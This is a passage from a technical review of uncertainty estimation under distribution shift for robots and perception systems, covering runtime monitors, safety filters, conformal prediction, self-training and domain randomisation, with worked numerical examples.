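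| Robust imitative planning | At least one ensemble member rejects a dangerous plan | An overcautious plan or a needless request for help | Roads where all members prefer the same bad plan |
| UNISafe | The robot starts in familiar conditions | A replaced action or an unfinished task | Changed physics on which the ensemble agrees |
| Fallback control | Calibration faults resemble those met in use | The rest of the run | A new kind of perception fault |

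The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how the controller responds to an alarm. Suppose a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the others. Over a run of 300 steps, TRIAGE would respond unnecessarily about once every three runs, each time for a single step. The fallback control that Sinha and colleagues describe can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so false alarms would end about 26% of runs early.

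The threshold also has to be set using data collected while the robot is operating. When Kumar and colleagues set TRIAGE's dynamics threshold from separate recorded steps, it triggered on more than 98% of undisturbed steps. Errors were 5 to 10 times as large once the policy was running, because each action affected the next observation. Recalibrating on a short undisturbed run reduced the false-alarm rate to below 1%.

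Several of these methods are vulnerable to changed dynamics. ATOM-CBF corrects for errors in the estimated position of an obstacle, but its barrier condition still relies on a model of the car's motion. Fallback control assumes that the aircraft's brakes work within known limits, so an icy runway could make the planned stop unsafe even if the monitor detects every vision failure. Either method could add prediction error as a second signal and reduce speed when that error rises. This would give some protection after the robot's motion starts to differ from the prediction, but engineers would still need to leave enough margin to keep the robot safe until then.

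### When the response causes a shift

A controller's corrections can take a robot into unfamiliar states. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a safety filter to vision-language-action policies on a real arm. The filter changed the arm's movements to avoid an obstacle blocking its usual path. The arm collided in every run without the filter and in none with it. But with the filter, the success rate of a policy called π0.5 fell from 30% to 5% at putting a sponge in a basket, and from 45% to 5% at closing a drawer.

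The filter had pushed the arm away from the paths in the training demonstrations, and the policy had not learned how to continue from there. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations that took several different paths, its success rate with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%. Each result comes from only 20 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The drop in success caused by the filter also depended on the policy. With the filter, another model, GR00T N1.5, fell from 70% to 40% success on the drawer task but did about as well as before on the sponge task.

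This filter responded to the obstacle's position, not to uncertainty. If a filter's margin also grew with an uncertainty score, a detour could make the observations less familiar, raise the score and force an even wider detour. Engineers therefore need to calibrate and test the monitor, the policy and the response together.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) notes that its safety guarantee for robots that infer what other agents will do may fail when the robot's actions change the distribution of situations it meets. The paper suggests that whenever the quality of the inferences is low, the robot switch to a more conservative filter that doesn't depend on them.

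## How can training, recalibration and new data deal with both?

A safe response during a run leaves the model unchanged, so the robot will have the same trouble the next time it meets the same conditions. Between runs, engineers can recalibrate the model or retrain it. Recalibration makes the model's uncertainty estimates match its errors but doesn't reduce the errors. Retraining can reduce them, but only if the new data are relevant to their cause.

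### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose a vision system estimates the distance to an obstacle, and its errors on nine held-out frames are 1 cm, 2 cm and so on up to 9 cm. If the next frame comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. There is an 80% chance that it is among the eight smallest, and therefore at most 8 cm, so the 80% bound is 8 cm. A 95% bound would be infinite, because there is a 10% chance that the new error is larger than all nine.

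The argument works for any model and any distribution of errors, but it needs the ten frames to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this condition.

#### Reweighting for covariate shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. The weight $w(x)$ is the density ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. For a new input $x$, calibration example $i$ receives the share

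$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the new input receives the remaining share, $w(x)/\big(\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)\big)$. Its error is still unknown, so the method counts it as infinite. The bound is the smallest error at which the cumulative share reaches the target.

Suppose one in seven frames was taken at night when the engineers collected the calibration data, and four in seven are taken at night now. A night frame has a weight of (4/7)/(1/7) = 4, and a day frame has a weight of (3/7)/(6/7) = 0.5. The errors of 8 and 9 cm came from night frames, the other seven errors came from day frames, and the next frame is also a night frame. The weights add up to 7 × 0.5 + 2 × 4 + 4 = 15.5.

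| Errors up to | Share with equal weights | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 70% | 23% |
| 8 cm | 80% | 48% |
| 9 cm | 90% | 74% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

The 70% bound rises from 7 to 9 cm, and the 80% bound becomes infinite. The old bound of 8 cm looked well supported only because most of the evidence came from daytime. By a common formula, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, the effective sample size of these nine frames is about 3.9. Making the 80% bound finite again would take two more night frames or nine more day frames.

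Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Reweighting with the true density ratios raised this to 90.8%, and ratios estimated with a classifier gave 91.0%. The reweighted results varied more between random splits than the ordinary results without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

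The test was easier than most problems in robotics because it had only five input variables and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift the researchers had created. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Camera images have many more dimensions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that such weights are difficult to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, which has held back their practical use.

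In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) prove limits on the true failure rate when the ratios are only estimates. These limits depend on the error in the weights and on any change in $p(y \mid x)$, or concept shift, which reweighting assumes is absent. Suppose a knock to the camera adds 3 cm to every error while the images look the same. The weights all stay at 1 and the bound stays at 8 cm, but it now holds only for frames whose error would have been 5 cm or less, about half of them.

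The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies what the engineers can guarantee for that one set. In an example where a small group of inputs becomes 21 times as common, any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is only as strong as if the calibration set were 1/21 of its size, even though the weights of all the other inputs barely change.

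#### Adjusting the bound as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference needs no density ratios. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the bound after each miss and narrow it after each success. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ is the rate that the method uses to set the bound at step $t$, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

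where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size.

With a target miss rate of 20% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. If the same nine errors have equal weights and fog suddenly raises every new error to 12 cm, the error in the first frame exceeds the initial bound of 8 cm. This miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to 0.16, which raises the bound to 9 cm, but the second frame is also a miss. $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.12, and the bound stays at 9 cm. After a third miss, $\alpha_t$ is 0.08 and the bound is infinite.

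Because $\alpha_t$ can't drift far below 0 or above 1, the actual miss rate has to approach the target over time. In this example, it is within $17/T$ of the target after $T$ steps, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, but it is weak for any single moment. A useless system that gave an infinite bound 80% of the time and a bound of zero the rest would also have a miss rate of 20%.

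Gibbs and Candès also showed how closely $\alpha_t$ follows the best value at each moment, assuming that the engineer knows the size of the shift, the data follow a particular kind of random process and nobody refits the model. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes all three assumptions, and its method adapts when the speed of the shift changes.

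The adaptive method can adjust only after the outcome is observed. For a dynamics model, the outcome is usually available at the next step, so recent work in control has favoured this method. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses it to set safety constraints for a robot whose motion has unknown noise. Its intervals can extend further on one side than the other, which is useful when errors towards an obstacle are larger than errors away from it.

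Even in control, the outcome may be only partly visible. A drone can measure how far a gust has moved it, but not the force that its model predicted. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) deals with this missing label and extends the coverage guarantee to predictions several steps ahead.

Reweighting suits cases where engineers know about the change in advance. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies it to models that classify whole trajectories by rules about what happens and when. *Conformal Policy Control* applies it to policy optimisation, where changing the policy changes the inputs.

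### Training on unlabelled images

Labelling every pixel of a street scene is slow, but a car can record unlabelled images wherever it drives. Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, use such images to teach a network where it is likely to be wrong. The network labels each pixel by comparing its features with a typical feature vector for each class, called a prototype. Training on the new images then repeats these steps:

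1. Make two versions of each unlabelled image by cropping it and changing its colours, and label the pixels in both.
2. Find the share of pixels that get the same label in both versions.
3. Set a similarity threshold so that the same share of pixels counts as certain. Pixels too far from every prototype count as uncertain.
4. Train the network to label the two versions more alike, but only at the certain pixels.

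The last step pulls only the features of pixels judged certain towards their prototypes, so distance from the prototypes becomes a better sign of error. After training, the network needs only one pass per image.

The labelled images came from Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrongly labelled pixels above correctly labelled ones in three new places.

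| Method | London | New Forest | Scottish Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble, entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| New method, without images of the new place | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| New method, with unlabelled images of the new place | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| The same, after first training on London | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |

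Much of the gain came from the unlabelled images, because the same training procedure did much worse when it reused Cityscapes images instead. Adapting the model to London before the Highlands also helped, probably because each step was a smaller shift.

Training on unlabelled images improved the network's accuracy less than its ability to recognise where it fails. In the Highlands, a network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 39.4% of pixels correctly, and one also trained on unlabelled Highland images labelled 43.1% correctly.

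More varied labelled data can sometimes have the same effect. When Williams and colleagues replaced Cityscapes with Berkeley DeepDrive, a larger and more diverse labelled dataset, the ordinary ensemble's AUROC in the Highlands rose from 0.629 to 0.862. That was slightly better than the 0.855 their own method achieved at best with the same labels, although their method was still clearly better in London.

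Agreement between two versions of an image is a stand-in for accuracy, and a network can achieve perfect agreement by giving every pixel the same label. When Williams and colleagues used the same kind of output stage for both versions, nearly all the features gathered around one prototype, "road", and accuracy collapsed. In London, the AUROC for detecting errors was still 0.851, so an engineer who checked only that number would have missed the failure. Using a different output stage for each version prevented the collapse, and extra training terms that spread the features out improved the results further. Neither change corrects an error that the network makes in both versions, such as labelling a pile of logs as a vehicle.

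### Trusting pseudo-labels according to uncertainty

Domain adaptation usually aims to make the model more accurate in the new setting. In self-training, a common form, a "teacher" network labels images from the new domain and a "student" network learns from these pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so when the teacher confidently mislabels an image, the student learns the error and the averaging passes it back to the teacher.

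Yao, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Epistemic Uncertainty in Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation*, weaken this loop by giving uncertain pseudo-labels less weight. They train a small extra output to predict the size of the network's error from how closely a pixel's features match a set of learned prototypes. This resembles DEUP, except that the extra output learns from errors on the main network's own training images.

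Their labelled images came from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and the new domain was Cityscapes, without its labels. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes (100 is perfect).

| Training | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Game images only | 36.0 |
| Self-training, weighted by confidence | 52.2 |
| Self-training, weighted by epistemic uncertainty | 54.6 |
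| The same, with more examples of poorly learned classes | 58.3 |

A further round of training, in which a new student learned from the finished model, raised the score to 61.2. Most of the gain over training on the game images alone came from self-training. Replacing confidence with epistemic uncertainty added a useful 2.4 points, but this doesn't show that the estimate catches most wrong labels. With labelled images from a different synthetic collection, the full method scored 57.7 on 16 classes, behind a competing method's 59.8.

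Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of pixels and the uncertainty estimate catches three-quarters of these mistakes. The method gives the caught pixels a weight of 0.2 and all other pixels a weight of 0.9. Wrong labels then make up about 9% of the total weight, down from 20%, but 60% of the weight still on wrong labels comes from the mistakes that the uncertainty estimate missed.

Weighting also can't supply a correct label that the teacher never produces. The score for trains was 2.1 before adaptation, 0.0 after ordinary self-training and 1.0 in Yao and colleagues' final model, while two competing methods scored above 40 on trains. A few human labels for trains would probably have helped more than a better estimate of uncertainty.

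### Domain randomisation

Engineers can add changes they foresee to the training data. Domain randomisation does this in a simulator by randomly varying conditions such as lighting, textures, masses and friction. After a robot has trained under many kinds of simulated lighting, real-world lighting may fall within the range it was trained on.

A robot braking from 5 metres per second stops in about 1.6 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and in about 6.4 metres if it is 0.2. For a model trained only at 0.8, the slippery floor is a concept shift. Training on the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 covers both cases. But if the model receives only speed and command, it can't distinguish the floors, and the best it can do is predict a spread from 1.6 to 6.4 metres. As with the Jumbo shop signs, the broader training replaces a confident error with aleatoric uncertainty, and a controller that plans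 for the worst case will brake early on every floor.

Adding the robot's recent motion to the inputs can narrow the spread again, because wheel slip indicates a slippery floor. Varied training makes this information useful for prediction. The world model that Khan and Šiljak tested lacked such training, so it could fit its data without learning how the block moved between frames.

Randomisation protects a model only within the range of values used in training. Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 would increase the stopping distance to about 12.7 metres, twice the longest in training. Randomisation also covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary, so varying friction but not brake wear leaves worn brakes as dangerous as before.

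### Adding the likelihood of the input

In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue that models should report "domain uncertainty", based on how likely the input itself is under the training distribution. Like Li and colleagues, they separate doubt about the input's origin from doubt about the label. They argue that a better split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty won't solve the problem.

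An ensemble can express only a limited amount of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much information the label would give about which member produced it, and this is at most $\log_2 M$ bits for $M$ equally weighted members. Five members can therefore express at most 2.32 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Two very different shifts may both bring the score close to this limit, which makes them hard to tell apart.

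The ceiling that the number of ensemble members puts on mutual information seems less important than the paper suggests. The number of classes also limits mutual information, to $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes. For a yes/no question such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, two members are therefore enough to reach the maximum of 1 bit, and for ten classes, ten members are enough. The ceiling also doesn't explain why familiar and unfamiliar images get similar scores well below it. It is also irrelevant to the more serious failure the paper describes, in which all the members extrapolate to the same wrong answer.

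The experiment used five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a test set in which 20% of the images were house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy but not consistently higher epistemic uncertainty than familiar images, and the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose together from image to image. In another test, swapping up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training data raised average aleatoric uncertainty but left average epistemic uncertainty about the same, so the two estimates did respond differently to pure noise. The networks were only about 68% accurate on familiar images, and better ones might separate the house numbers more clearly.

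The proposal is to work with the joint distribution

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(x \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

so that a prediction scores well only if the input is plausible and the label is probable given the input. When the researchers discarded images in order of different scores, epistemic uncertainty gave the least accurate remainder. Aleatoric uncertainty and ordinary confidence did better, and confidence multiplied by the true input density did best. But no deployed system knows the true density. The result shows how much a perfect estimate would be worth, and says little about whether anyone can build one.

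Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that density estimation is hard and that generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Multiplying density by the classifier's confidence adds a problem of scale. If inputs have 1,000 features that follow a standard normal distribution, two typical inputs one standard deviation apart in log density differ in density by a factor of about five billion. With ten classes, the classifier's confidence in its top class varies by a factor of 10 at most. Ranking inputs by the product is therefore almost the same as ranking them by density alone.

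An engineer could replace the density with its rank among familiar inputs, which keeps it between 0 and 1. This fixes the scale but leaves the order unchanged, so the origin, which resembles none of the data, would still look like the most typical input. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that the product also hides the reason for a low score. A controller that responds differently to an unfamiliar scene and an ambiguous one needs the two numbers separately. Their argument for reporting a graded measure of familiarity alongside the prediction is therefore stronger than the argument for multiplying the two. Neither version detects a concept shift, because a joint distribution learned before the motor fault still describes the motor as it was then.

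### Choosing what to collect or change

The right remedy depends on why the model fails, and an uncertainty score alone rarely identifies the cause. A small labelled sample from the new conditions and some tests on the old data narrow down the possible causes.

| What the engineer observes | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar held-out data keeps falling as the training set grows | Too little data | More of the same data |
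| Error stays high even on the training data, although repeated measurements agree | A model that is too restricted | A different model |
| Error is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones | Covariate shift | Data from the new domain, at least partly labelled |
| Error rises on inputs that look familiar | Concept shift | New outcomes for those inputs, with less weight on the old ones |
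| The model gives confident labels to objects that fit none of its classes | Semantic shift | A new class, with examples |
| Repeated measurements of the same input give different outcomes | Aleatoric uncertainty | Another sensor, or wider error bounds |

Several causes can be present at once, and a remedy for one may make another worse. More data from the old domain helps a model that has too little, but it can also cause negative transfer. Sloman and colleagues warn that the error bound gives the least guidance to learners with negative transfer, who most need to reduce their error. It is safer to test directly, by training on half of the old data and then on all of it, and comparing the errors on the labelled sample from the new domain. If the error rises, collecting more old data is the wrong remedy.

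Uncertainty scores can help engineers choose which new images to label, but they shouldn't be the only criterion. Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 night frames, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 frames with the highest uncertainty. Labelling these 200 frames finds 60 errors, while labelling 200 at random would find about 20. But it misses the 40 errors where the detector was more confident, and a random sample would include about eight of those. The error rate among the uncertain frames is also 30%, well above the true rate of 10%. Engineers who label some of the most uncertain frames and a random sample of all the frames get useful training examples from the first group and a fair estimate of the error rate from the second.
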